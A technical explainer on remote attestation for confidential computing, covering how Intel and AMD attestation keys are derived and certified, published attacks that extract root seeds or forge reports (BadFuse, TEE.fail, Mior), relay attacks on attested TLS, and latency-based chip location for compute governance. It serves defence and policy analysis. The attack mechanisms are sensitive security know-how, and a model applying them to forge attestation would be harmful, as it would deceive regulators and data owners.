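If the hospital built the virtual machine itself, it can calculate the launch digest in advance. Asad and colleagues point to an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that calculates it from the firmware, kernel, initial file system, command line and number of virtual processors. The number of virtual processors affects the digest because the starting registers of each one take up a measured page.

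Customers who use somebody else's software need another way to learn the expected hash. The publisher can announce it, but customers then have to trust that it belongs to the program the publisher describes. Publishing the source code helps only if outsiders can compile it and get exactly the same file, which is called a reproducible build. This takes some care, because a timestamp in the file or a slightly different library version changes the hash. An auditor can then read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the measurement in the report.

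A publisher could still prepare a special version for one customer and give only that customer its hash. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that its operator can add to, and outsiders can detect if the operator changes or removes existing entries. If customers accept only software on the list, the publisher has to list the special version publicly. Outsiders also have to compare their copies of the list, in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

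Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind for AI requests that need larger models than a phone or laptop can run. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running "publicly listed software". Apple records the software's measurements in a transparency log. According to text reproduced on ComputerBase, it also promised to publish every production version for inspection within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Researchers can check the published files against the log, but 9to5Mac reported that they have source code for only part of the system. They must examine the rest in compiled form, which is slower and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss.

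The log prevents Apple from quietly sending one person's requests to servers running special software, as long as that person's device enforces the rule. But Apple makes the servers' chips and software, supplies the list of approved measurements, and writes the software on users' devices that checks the servers. In the terms of RFC 9334, Apple is both endorser and reference value provider, and its code acts as the verifier. Outside researchers can catch Apple breaking its promise, but users have no verifier that is independent of Apple.

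### What a matching hash leaves open

A correct measurement only identifies the code, which may still be unsafe or do its job badly. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using attestation when a public agency scores grant applications with a language model. An auditor could confirm that the agency used the model and scoring rules it had declared, and that nobody changed the application or the score. The score could still be unfair, and Bicakci leaves that question to separate bias studies and human reviewers.

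Security flaws are a similar problem, because an attacker can exploit a bug in the hospital's approved kernel without changing the measurement. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker who does this before the guest requests its report can make the guest put the attacker's public key in the 64 bytes. The hospital's checks would all succeed, and the hospital would encrypt the disk key with the attacker's public key.

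Somebody has to examine the code itself, but attestation lets one examination cover every machine that runs the same version. A regulator could audit a program once and then recognise it by its hash on 10,000 servers. But every update changes the hash, including an urgent security fix. The regulator would have to either approve the fix before reviewing it fully or leave the servers running code with a known flaw until the review was finished.

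## Attestation keys and what happens when they leak

The hospital trusts an attestation report because only a genuine processor should hold the key that signs it. An attacker who copies that key out of a chip can forge a report on a laptop with no TEE. The forged report contains the measurement of the hospital's approved software, the newest firmware version, and a single hash of the hospital's nonce and the attacker's public key. It passes all the hospital's checks, so the hospital encrypts the disk key with the attacker's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it.

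A customer who rents cloud servers usually accepts a report from any genuine processor. So a dishonest operator could extract the key from one old second-hand chip and use it to forge reports for every machine in the building, even if the other chips' keys were safe.

### Intel's chain and AMD's chain

Both vendors connect each chip to a root key through a short series of certificates.

| | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
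|---|---|---|
| Root key, which the vendor keeps | SGX Root CA key | AMD Root Key (ARK), one for each product line |
| Intermediate key, which the vendor keeps | PCK CA key | AMD SEV Key (ASK) |
| Key that belongs to one machine | Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) |
| Key that signs reports | The quoting enclave's attestation key | The VCEK |

Each Intel processor contains a root provisioning key, and Intel keeps a copy, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a computing platform that uses SGX. The processor derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from this root key, but only for the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which Intel signs. The derivation includes the enclave signer's identity, so another company's enclave would get a different, useless key. The certification enclave uses the PCK to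 certify the quoting enclave's attestation key.

An attacker with the attestation key can forge quotes. An attacker with the PCK can also certify any number of new attestation keys. TEE.fail extracted the PCK by observing memory traffic. On servers with several processors, the owner has to register the machine before Intel certifies its PCK. Cheng and colleagues explain that Intel first checks whether the processors and their firmware are in good standing.

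AMD's VCEK signs reports directly. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives the ARK and ASK certificates a life of 25 years and each VCEK certificate seven. AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request, for the chip and firmware version specified, and does not store it. Customers can request a certificate for firmware that AMD has not yet released, so they can install a security fix as soon as it arrives.

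A VCEK certificate reveals which chip signed a report, which some cloud companies prefer to hide. Asad and colleagues describe an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD derives from a secret it keeps for each cloud company. The VLEK's certificate does not identify the chip. But the VLEK reaches the machine over a channel that the VCEK protects, so its security depends on the VCEK staying secret.

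### A different key for each firmware version

In the first two generations of SEV, a chip's key stayed the same whatever firmware it ran. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, extract the key and then sign reports that listed the newest version. No update could fix this. For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware version through a chain of hashes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reconstructed this chain from the firmware.

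Each piece of firmware has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The chain starts from a 256-bit root seed in the chip's fuses:

`T(255) = root seed`

`T(i − 1) = H(T(i))`

A newer version is therefore closer to the root seed, and each older version is one more hash away.

Suppose there were only five versions, 0 to 4, the root seed were 37, and H simply took the last two digits of a number's square. The square of 37 is 1,369, so the next value is 69, and the chain continues in the same way:

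| Firmware version | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of T | 37 | 69 | 61 | 21 | 41 |

If the chip is about to start version 2, its BootROM (the permanent start-up code in the silicon) reads 37 and computes the chain. It then erases 37 and 69 and blocks further reading of the fuses until the machine loses power. It passes two values to the firmware. One is a hash of 61 with a row of zeros in front, which leads to the version 2 key. The other is 21, from which the firmware can compute the keys for versions 1 and 0.

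An attacker who takes over version 2 gets these two values. To sign as version 3, the attacker needs 69 and has to work backwards from 21 to find it. The squares of 11, 39, 61 and 89 all end in 21, and the attacker can't tell which is the right one. With numbers this small, the attacker could try all four. With a real cryptographic hash and 256-bit seeds, finding even one candidate is infeasible.

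AMD designed the firmware to be able to compute older keys because, after an update, a machine may have to keep signing with the previous version's key until its customers have the new certificate. This is why SEV-SNP lets the host set REPORTED_TCB below the installed version.

On Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, the security processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode each have a version number. The bootloader's chain produces the seed for the SEV firmware's chain, which in turn produces the seed for the microcode's. The zeros keep a value in one chain from also being valid in the next. The final VCEK depends on all three version numbers.

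Firmware numbered 255, at the top of the chain, would receive T(254), one hash from the root seed, and could compute the keys for every lower version. The scheme therefore depends on the BootROM to keep the root seed secret and to reject any firmware numbered 255 that AMD has not signed.

### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recovered the root seed from Milan processors using only software. Their attack has two parts, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

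MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor. AMD's signature on Milan firmware covers the encrypted file, and the chip doesn't check the decrypted code. Every Milan chip protects the decryption key with the same secret, so anyone who learns it can substitute another key and change what the firmware decrypts to. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. It stopped encrypting Milan's firmware and raised the bootloader's version number.

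The BootROM cannot change and still accepts the old firmware, so an operator can reinstall that firmware and exploit the flaw. But the chip then derives only the old version's key, and the hash chain prevents the operator from signing as a newer version. AMD's fix would have been sufficient if the seed had stayed secret.

BadFuse describes two ways to learn the seed by writing to the chip's fuses. The chip prevents software from reading the secret fuses after startup, but the security processor's firmware can still write to them. Shen and Qin found that they could install their own public key as the key the chip uses to check firmware, then sign firmware numbered 255. They could also alter the seed's fuses and observe whether the attestation key changed. This second method ruins the seed in the chip, but the attacker keeps a copy of the original. AMD had designed an error check for the seed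 that could have exposed such changes, but it was switched off.

With the root seed, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. An operator can carry out the attack without opening the server, by replacing its stored firmware through the management controller that data centres use for remote administration. AMD's threat model treats the operator's software as hostile, so the attack falls within it, unlike most earlier ways of extracting these keys. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy.

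Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026, and BadFuse on April 8. AMD asked them to keep MilanLaunchy confidential until May 12 because it also affected some workstation processors. On April 29, AMD replied that BadFuse needed no action, since an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, describes MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that the company had mitigated in 2021, and does not mention BadFuse.

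AMD's reply is hard to accept because, although MilanLaunchy fails on newer firmware, the operator chooses the firmware and can go back to the old version long enough to extract the seed. The 2021 fix worked because customers could reject reports signed with the old version's key. An operator with the root seed can sign with the newest version's key, so setting a minimum version no longer helps. Asad and colleagues point out that the attack exploited flaws around the key derivation, not in the derivation itself. That is encouraging for later chips, but customers still cannot tell a sound Milan chip from one whose seed someone has copied.

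Researchers had extracted keys from both vendors' chips before. Shen and Qin recount that Robert Buhren and colleagues showed in 2019 how to extract the unchanging key from early SEV chips after downgrading the firmware. In 2021 Buhren's team disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor to make it accept unsigned firmware, and extracted seeds from three generations of chips, including Milan. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, a researcher named Ermolov read the SGX root provisioning key out of Intel's Gemini Lake Celerons, an older line of low-cost processors. Ermolov used a debugging mode that Intel reserves for hardware developers under contract.

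### Replacing keys and revoking chips

If an attacker steals a key through a firmware flaw but the root seed is safe, the vendor can recover by fixing the flaw and raising the version number. Every updated chip then derives a new key, and customers stop accepting the old version. Intel does much the same, with a separate PCK certificate for each firmware level.

AMD followed this procedure after researchers found that its processors did not properly verify microcode signatures. It issued new microcode, and on some machines new SEV firmware, so that a guest could confirm the fix from its attestation report. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a similar fix, released in December 2025, for an attack that requires physical access and that AMD considered outside its threat model. A bit in the attestation report shows whether the fix is present.

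Recovery also invalidates old reports. Some reports certify a finished computation, for example that a TEE compiled a program from particular source code. *Attestable Audit*, a 2026 proposal for attesting the compilation and auditing of secret software, requires the computation to run again on an updated machine once the vendor revokes the firmware version that produced the report. Compiling a program again takes little compute, but a company could hardly repeat a three-month training run because somebody later found a firmware flaw. A regulator that kept accepting reports dated before the discovery might accept forged ones, because the company could have known about the flaw earlier and anyone with the key can write any date.

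When a key leaks from a single chip, the vendor can revoke that chip's certificate. In late 2025 the TEE.fail researchers ran an automated program that signed false quotes with a genuine key. Intel added the key to its revocation list and asked everyone who checks quotes to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9. The researchers had supplied a sample checking tool with a saved copy of the old list, and Intel warned that this tool would keep accepting the false quotes.

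Customers who check quotes themselves may be using stale revocation lists. Under Intel's original scheme, customers sent every quote to an Intel service, which could reject a revoked key immediately. They now download certificates and revocation lists and can reuse them for some time. This makes them less dependent on Intel's servers, but a revocation has no effect until they update their copies.

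AMD's certificates are poorly suited to revoking single chips. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. In Debian's copy of *verify.go*, Google's code for checking AMD reports, a programmer commented that AMD is not expected ever to revoke a VCEK, because higher version numbers replace old certificates. The code therefore checks only whether AMD has revoked the intermediate key. The hospital's check of AMD's list would not catch a key stolen from one chip, and after BadFuse a higher version number would not help either. The hospital would need its own list of rejected chips, but a VLEK report might not reveal which chip it came from.

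Vendors also need time to revoke a leaked key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation running a machine issue its own certificate for the chip, which it could revoke without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests, checking the extra certificate added about 5 milliseconds. This helps if the organisation wants to stop a stolen key from being used, but a company that stole the key from its own chip to deceive a regulator would have no reason to revoke the certificate.

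None of these remedies works until somebody discovers the theft. A forged signature passes the same check as a genuine one, so the report doesn't reveal that the key was stolen. Intel relies partly on people reporting suspected misuse. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question Elod posted on Intel's user forum, raises the case of a second-hand processor whose key was extracted months or years before the new owner installed it. Even if the new owner locked the server in a guarded room, whoever extracted the key could still sign reports in the processor's name. An attacker who rarely used the key might keep it valid for years.

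### Trusting the company at the top

Vendors can forge reports without attacking any chip. Sakurai notes that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret used to derive it. Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root provisioning key, and AMD certifies any chip at any version on request, which it could do only if it can compute the matching keys. A dishonest vendor could certify a key for a chip that does not exist. It could also sign as a real chip, so that nobody would see an unfamiliar one. An intruder with access to the vendor's key servers could do the same.

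Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. This suits the hospital, since AMD has little reason to want patients' scans. A government checking a rival state has more to worry about, because another government may be able to give the vendor orders.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs and to verify the limit with attestation reports. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so China would have to consider that the US government might order one of them to certify false devices, letting American data centres produce compliant reports while breaking the limit. The US government could also use forged reports from chips in China to accuse China of a violation. American inspectors would have less reason to fear an American vendor, but the chips they checked would be in Chinese buildings, where the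 owner could try to extract the keys. If the chips came from a Chinese vendor, the two governments' worries about the vendor would be reversed.

A certificate from the chip's owner, as Sakurai proposes, would not stop the vendor from faking evidence. The checker compares the chip identifier in the owner's certificate with the one in the vendor's evidence, and the vendor could put an approved identifier in a false certificate. The two governments could instead require a second signature from a key that the vendor never had. This seems technically possible, since Sharemind notes that SGX processors already contain some root key material unknown to Intel. But both governments would have to examine the chip's design and manufacture closely enough to believe that the chip kept the second key secret and signed only genuine measurements.

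### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Extraction attacks steal keys from one chip at a time. Someone who broke the signature algorithm could compute private keys, including the vendor's root key, from public ones without touching a chip. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA, which AMD uses for its root and intermediate keys, and ECDSA, the elliptic-curve method that Intel and AMD use to sign reports. Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less, so measurements, which are hashes, would still identify software, but nobody could trust the signatures on them.

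Quantum computers may not be the only danger. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect attestation. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

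NIST's standards include two signature schemes that could replace RSA and ECDSA. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for attesting industrial controllers, describes ML-DSA as fast to sign with and SLH-DSA as slower and needing more bandwidth. It proposes that a device sign checkpoints that each cover a series of reports, instead of signing every report. The extra time and bandwidth would hardly matter to the hospital, which needs one signature when its server starts, but could matter to a regulator that wanted frequent reports from many thousands of chips.

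Report formats would also have to change. The ECDSA signatures AMD uses take up 96 bytes each, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420, more than twice the size of a whole SEV-SNP report today.

Chips already in use may be impossible to convert fully to post-quantum signatures. Milan's BootROM checks firmware with an RSA signature and contains a fixed hash of AMD's public key. AMD could perhaps write firmware that signs reports with ML-DSA, but an attacker who had broken RSA could sign different firmware, give it version number 255 and obtain the seeds for every version. Full conversion would therefore require new processors with a post-quantum check in the BootROM.

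Old reports would also lose their value as evidence. A regulator might keep years of ECDSA-signed reports on a company's computing, but once anyone could forge such signatures, the company could claim that an incriminating report was forged. To prevent this, the regulator could record a hash of each report in a public log when the report arrives, which would prove that it existed before forgery became possible.

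## Tying a report to a connection, a machine and a place

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine processor somewhere is running the approved software. It does not show whether that processor is at the other end of the hospital's connection, who owns the processor, or which building it is in. The hospital could send its disk key in a single encrypted message, but to send scans and receive diagnoses all day, it needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE that produced the report.

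### Attested TLS, message by message

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. The client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, a value computed from it. The server picks a secret number y and sends g^y. Each side combines its own secret with the other's value to get the same shared secret, g^xy, which an eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot feasibly compute. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret and the handshake messages.

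At this point the client doesn't know who sent g^y, so an ordinary server sends a certificate with its name and public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes Intel's RA-TLS, which puts the data that ties the report to the connection inside the certificate, so existing TLS software works unchanged.

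RA-TLS prepares its report before the client connects. Later designs request a new report during each handshake. One of them belongs to Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data together. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe its messages. With the hospital as the client, they would run as follows:

1. The hospital sends g^x and a random 64-byte nonce.

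2. The program in the TEE creates a key pair for this connection only. As with the disk key, it puts a hash of its public key and the nonce in the report's 64 bytes of workload data.

3. The program sends g^y and a certificate containing the public key and the report. It signs the handshake with the private key.

4. The hospital checks that signature, then checks the report as it did before releasing the disk key.

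5. If everything matches, the hospital completes the handshake and sends its scans, encrypted with keys derived from g^xy.

The public key ties the report to whoever can sign with the private key, but nothing in the report depends on g^xy, the secret that protects the scans.

### Diversion and relay

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the hospital's first message to a different server that runs the same software in a TEE. That server carries out the remaining steps correctly, so all the hospital's checks succeed. An ordinary certificate would have exposed the switch by naming the wrong server. But Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that RA-TLS and a design then before the IETF send attestation evidence in place of that certificate. They warn that an attacker who compromised one TEE anywhere in the world could use it against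 every such connection. The hospital can prevent diversion by also requiring an ordinary certificate for the server's name.

In a relay attack, the attacker answers the hospital's connection and obtains the report from a genuine TEE, without stealing any key. This is easiest if the report contains only the nonce. After step 1, the attacker opens a second connection to the genuine server, sends it the hospital's nonce and gets back a report containing that nonce. In step 3, the attacker sends the hospital this report with the attacker's own public key and half of the shared secret. The hospital finds the right nonce in a genuine report and encrypts its scans with keys that the attacker also has.

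Cocos AI's hash would expose this, because the attacker's public key doesn't match the report. To pass the check, the attacker would have to present the TEE's public key and sign the handshake with the TEE's private key, which should never leave the TEE. If it does, the attacker can sign a handshake that contains their own half of the shared secret, and the relay works again.

### Seven bindings

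Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a formal analysis of these designs with Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled attested TLS in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol by someone who can read, block and forge network messages. A secure design had to meet this condition for every report:

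`if Client(report, x) and Server(report, y), then x = y`

Here x is the secret the client holds when it accepts the report, and y is the secret the server holds when it produces the report. (They are not the x and y of the handshake.) In a relay, the hospital shares one secret with the attacker and the TEE shares a different one with the attacker, so x and y differ.

The researchers applied the condition to three secrets: g^xy, the key that encrypts the end of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards. A design that meets the condition for the data key also meets it for the other two. The researchers tested seven choices for the report's 64 bytes. The systems listed here come from their slides and from a later IETF draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

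| What the 64 bytes depend on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, original design |
| A separate attestation nonce | No system named |
| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No system named |
| The server's public key | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named |
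| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven met the condition even for g^xy. The result assumes that the cryptography is sound and that only the server proves its identity. The team also assumed that the designs had already fixed the diversion problem, to show that relays would remain even then.

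*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) states that, for bindings that include the public key, the result also assumes the attacker has the TEE's private TLS key. This assumption weakens the finding for most of the products named, since an attacker who can read a key from a TEE's memory can often read the scans there too. Cocos AI also creates a new key for each connection, so the attacker would have to get it while the hospital was waiting for the handshake to finish.

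But a TLS key can leak even when the rest of the memory doesn't. A program might receive its key from outside the TEE, or generate one that an attacker can guess. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose random-number instruction could signal success while returning values that were not random enough, and the attestation report would still look normal.

A stolen key is most useful if the system doesn't demand a new report for each connection. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that an attacker who broke into one session of Meta's system could have reused its report indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere in the world. Trail of Bits reports that Meta addressed the problem. Sardar argues that Meta did not ensure that reports were fresh, because it relied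 on TLS's own nonce instead of a separate one for attestation. Sardar also notes that the audit used no formal methods and missed the relay attack.

### The replies

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025 and raised the issue with the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI conceded in February that its report was not bound to the TLS session. Miladinovic and colleagues argued that the TEE's memory isolation was still the main defence, but accepted that security should not depend entirely on one key staying secret. They planned to adopt a fix from Sardar's team that ties the report to the handshake key, and to explore post-handshake attestation.

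In March the flaw received a public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines, according to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare this score with those of other attacks on TEEs, several of which have lower scores or none, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is not very informative, because TEE.fail, for example, has no score even though it extracted a key that an attacker could use to forge reports outright.

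Cocos AI published two more advisories in August, each with a score of 9.1. One concerned a programming error in how its client checked the binding. On AMD machines, the client could accept a report whose 64 bytes were empty or missing, however well the binding itself was designed.

Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast in July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype the same month. In September, Privasys, another vendor, changed two of its TLS libraries to perform attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable then.

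### Attesting after the handshake

The client's data key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the certificate that carries the report. To be tied to that key, the report would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. Sardar's team therefore believes that attestation during the handshake can protect at most the handshake key.

The alternative is to complete the TLS handshake before generating the report. Both sides can then compute an exporter, a value derived from the connection's secrets, and the TEE can include it in its report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the hospital and another to the TEE, with different exporters, so a forwarded report fails the hospital's check. A stolen TLS key would not help the attacker pass this check, but a stolen attestation key would.

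The connection then opens before the hospital knows what is at the other end, so the hospital's software has to hold back the scans until the check succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which does this without changing TLS. It ties the report to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is trying to standardise attested TLS. A draft of its charter rules out changes to TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys, and commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis. At a meeting in March 2026, Yaron Sheffer asked the group to adopt a design that attests during the handshake. Sardar objected that the design changed how TLS derives keys, according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group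 meeting*.

Sardar is also the first author of the competing proposal, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, which attests after the handshake. The design Sheffer presented has five authors, and four of them, including Sheffer, also co-wrote this proposal. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* document list shows that in September both were still individual drafts that the seat group had not adopted. The newer version of Sheffer's design adds attestation after the handshake for long connections, and Sardar's group asks what the earlier report then contributes.

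### Tying a chip to its owner

Even a report bound to the right connection could come from a machine in an attacker's workshop. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap circuit board that an attacker can install in minutes and use to forge Intel TDX reports. Customers therefore need to know who has physical access to the machine.

A customer could keep a list of the chips in a trusted data centre and reject reports from any others. Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates for their own chips, which would achieve the same result without customers keeping lists. Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack, so proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation removes the danger. Sakurai makes the same argument about relays, where it is weaker. If a software bug leaked a TLS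 key from one of the cloud company's own machines, the company's certificate would still be valid and the relay would still succeed.

Someone also has to compile the list. Participants in the IETF discussion asked how a customer would learn which chip identifiers are legitimate, and cloud companies can hide them from customers. A regulator could send inspectors to record the identifiers on site. The company could then no longer forge reports with a key from an unlisted second-hand chip, but it could still forge them with a key extracted from a listed one. The list also would not show whether the company had moved a chip to another country after the inspection.

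### Measuring distance by delay

Tying a report to a place matters for export controls. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that the controls on AI chips rely on someone being able to detect chips rerouted through third countries, but do not provide a way to do it. Measuring how quickly a chip answers a message could help, because no signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be.

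A regulator would place a trusted server, or landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds:

`distance in kilometres ≤ 300 × t / 2`

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The company could not hide a chip in China by forwarding the nonce through a computer in Singapore, because the message would still have to travel to China and back.

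A fast reply proves that the chip is near a landmark, because the owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. The chip may look much more distant than it is even if the owner adds no delay, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and networks get congested. The regulator would therefore repeat the test and use the fastest reply. Each landmark's result would place the chip within a circle around that landmark, and using several landmarks would narrow the area to where the circles overlap.

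The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the distance estimate, by 150 kilometres per millisecond, and security processors are often slow. A chip could instead agree on a secret with the landmark in advance, answer the nonce with a quick checksum based on that secret, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. Telling one building from another would need much finer timing, since an error of 10 microseconds corresponds to 1.5 kilometres.

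The measurement also locates the key, which may not be where the chip is. If the company copied the key out of the chip, it could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the landmark and ship the chip to China. The owner could also move an intact chip between tests, so the regulator would have to test regularly and treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect. And a customer in China can still use a chip that stays in Singapore by renting it over the internet.

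## Attacks by hostile host software

All the hospital's checks depend on the processor keeping the host's software out of the hospital's virtual machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken into AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs using only software that the operator controls, although both companies say these VMs withstand a hostile host. Some of the attacks corrupt the protection while the machine sets it up. Others infer secrets from traces that a computation leaves in shared hardware, with the protection still in place.

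### Why start-up is delicate on AMD chips

SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table (RMP) cannot protect itself until the security processor has filled it in, so something else has to keep the hypervisor out of it at start-up. Schlüter and Shinde, of ETH Zurich, worked out how AMD does this from its documents, patents and firmware source code.

The hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and tells the security processor to initialize it. The security processor checks that no virtual machine is running and that all the main cores have the same settings for routing memory requests. It then temporarily blocks the main cores from sending writes to the table's memory and makes the memory controller discard any writes that arrive anyway. After filling in the table, the security processor removes both restrictions, and from then on the table protects its own memory.

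The security processor reaches the table through the Infinity Fabric, the interconnect that links it to the main cores, the memory and the attached devices. The host's software configures parts of this interconnect, so a hostile host may be able to influence where the security processor's reads and writes go.

For each guest, the security processor keeps a page in ordinary memory with the guest's measurement and its policy, including whether the host may debug it. Asad and colleagues explain that the RMP marks this page as immutable. A host that can change the RMP can therefore tamper with the records behind the attestation report, in addition to exposing the guests' pages.

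### RMPocalypse and Fabricked

In RMPocalypse, Schlüter and Shinde showed that the hypervisor could still write to the table's memory during start-up despite the barriers, and that a single 8-byte write was enough to compromise the whole table. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The researchers used it to forge attestation, insert their own code into a guest, restore old register contents and switch on debugging. They told AMD on February 3, 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that AMD had released fixes.

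Fabricked, made public in April 2026, redirected the security processor's writes. Processors use addresses to reach both memory and devices such as network cards, and the interconnect has a list of which addresses belong to devices. The interconnect checked this list first even for the security processor's memory requests, which AMD's documentation implied would always go to memory. A hostile host could therefore send those requests to a device, and the table's memory kept the zeros it started with. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time, without physical access or any code running in the victim's virtual machine.

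### Mior

*Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, diverts the security processor's reads and writes in a different way, which AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop. The team sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card it controlled, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received, so start-up finished without errors. But part of the real table remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table's protections.

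In one test, the researchers switched on debugging for a confidential VM that had debugging off. The security processor would then decrypt the VM's contents for them or overwrite those contents on request. They tried this 1,000 times and it never failed. The hospital's check that debugging is off might not help, because the host could switch it on after the hospital had sent its disk key.

In another test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. For a regulator this is the more serious result, because a company could run an undeclared program and still produce reports with the approved measurement and a genuine signature, without stealing an attestation key.

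Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. The machine's owner can replace the BIOS, but an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor may not be able to. The researchers modified the BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked, which they consider fair because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as hostile. They ran Mior on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. They suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable, but could not test them because they had no such machines with a BIOS they could modify.

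AMD lists new SEV firmware, dated August 12, 2026, to protect against Mior. It planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December and to fix embedded chips later. Customers must then wait for a BIOS update from their server's manufacturer.

### A flaw in moving TDX virtual machines

Intel's protection has also failed during set-up, while a TDX module was rebuilding a virtual machine moved from another server. Cloud companies move running virtual machines so that they can repair or update a server without interrupting customers. Ordinarily, the two servers' hypervisors copy the memory. In TDX 1.5, the TDX module on the first server encrypts everything and the module on the second decrypts it, so the hypervisors carry only ciphertext.

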